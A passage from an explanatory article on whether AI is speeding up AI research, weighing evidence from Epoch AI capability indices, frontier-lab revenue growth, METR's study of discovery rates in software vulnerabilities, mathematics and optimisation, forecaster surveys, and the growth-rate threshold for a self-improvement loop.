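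Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher with three or four agents gets a lot more done, and some people can manage thirty or forty, but very few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Agents also tend to have the same ideas because they run on similar models. Lambert thinks the final limits will be the judgement of a few top researchers and the time that experiments take. He adds that managers will always have to decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power, though he considers this a smaller source of friction.

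A model could take over the job of assigning tasks, which weakens the argument about managing agents. Lambert replies that the models will soon run into the same problem. That seems plausible for copies of one model, but less so for a later generation with better judgement. The nanoGPT results, in which agents soon stopped improving while people continued to improve, support his point about narrow optimisation more directly.

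Lambert also predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. Whether it does depends on the scale used to measure it, as in chess. The Epoch index rises by about the same number of points each time training compute is multiplied by a given factor, so a straight line on the index is compatible with exponential growth in compute.

### The pace so far

AI progress has sped up in recent years, but this looks more like a one-time increase in pace than a continuing acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. A later Epoch AI analysis, using data up to September 2026, puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167,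 or about 16 points a year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to past results on four measures of capability, then checked which better predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The report attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People developed that method, so the acceleration isn't in itself evidence that AI was improving AI.

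Laboratories were also using far more resources. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the staff of leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year up to 2025. One might expect steady progress from a loop below the threshold while these inputs multiply.

Revenue has accelerated more visibly, and it matters because it pays for computing power. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and triples it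 every year, while another starts with 10 and multiplies it by ten every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, though neither company's growth rate has changed.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collects public records of discoveries, instead of test scores, and checks whether the rate of discovery changed around January 2026.

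| Field | What the public records show | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026; Firefox went from 210 to 342 | Sharp acceleration |
| Mathematics | AI helped to solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026; new papers in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July | Probably some acceleration, but hard to measure |
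| Optimisation | Seven long-running records, including the chess program Stockfish and the nanoGPT contest | No clear acceleration |

Not all of the first row is due to AI. Only 11% of the Firefox vulnerabilities show any sign that AI found them, compared with at least 18 of the 39 in OpenSSL. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used has also grown much more slowly than the number disclosed, perhaps because attacks often come months or years after disclosure.

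Optimisation is the closest of the three to algorithmic efficiency in the economic model, so the lack of acceleration there is evidence against a strong loop. Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. In the nanoGPT contest, five contributions credited to AI account for a fairly small share of the progress. METR finds this puzzling because other researchers have reported AI setting new records on several optimisation problems at trivial cost. One explanation is that laboratories keep their best algorithmic discoveries secret. Another is that people have spent far more money on using AI to find vulnerabilities than on using it for optimisation. METR used agents to collect the data and warns that it probably still contains mistakes.

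Forecasters surveyed by METR in August 2025 thought acceleration was possible but unlikely. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined it as a threefold speed-up in the growth of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The median expert gave this a 20% chance by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) 8%. Some participants seem to have understood the question differently, and all answered before most of the 2026 evidence existed.

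Laboratories can look for acceleration in their unpublished work. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its progress that it could attribute to AI, but outsiders can't easily check such findings. According to METR's *Updated Review* of the company's February 2026 risk report, the report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

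A doubling of the growth rate would also be a late sign that a loop had crossed the threshold. With a total elasticity of 1.1, the growth rate rises by only 7% each time algorithmic efficiency (A) doubles, so A would have to increase about a thousandfold before the growth rate doubled. Burtsev therefore recommends measuring how much each new model speeds up the work on the next one, and how much harder that work has become, instead of waiting for overall growth to accelerate.
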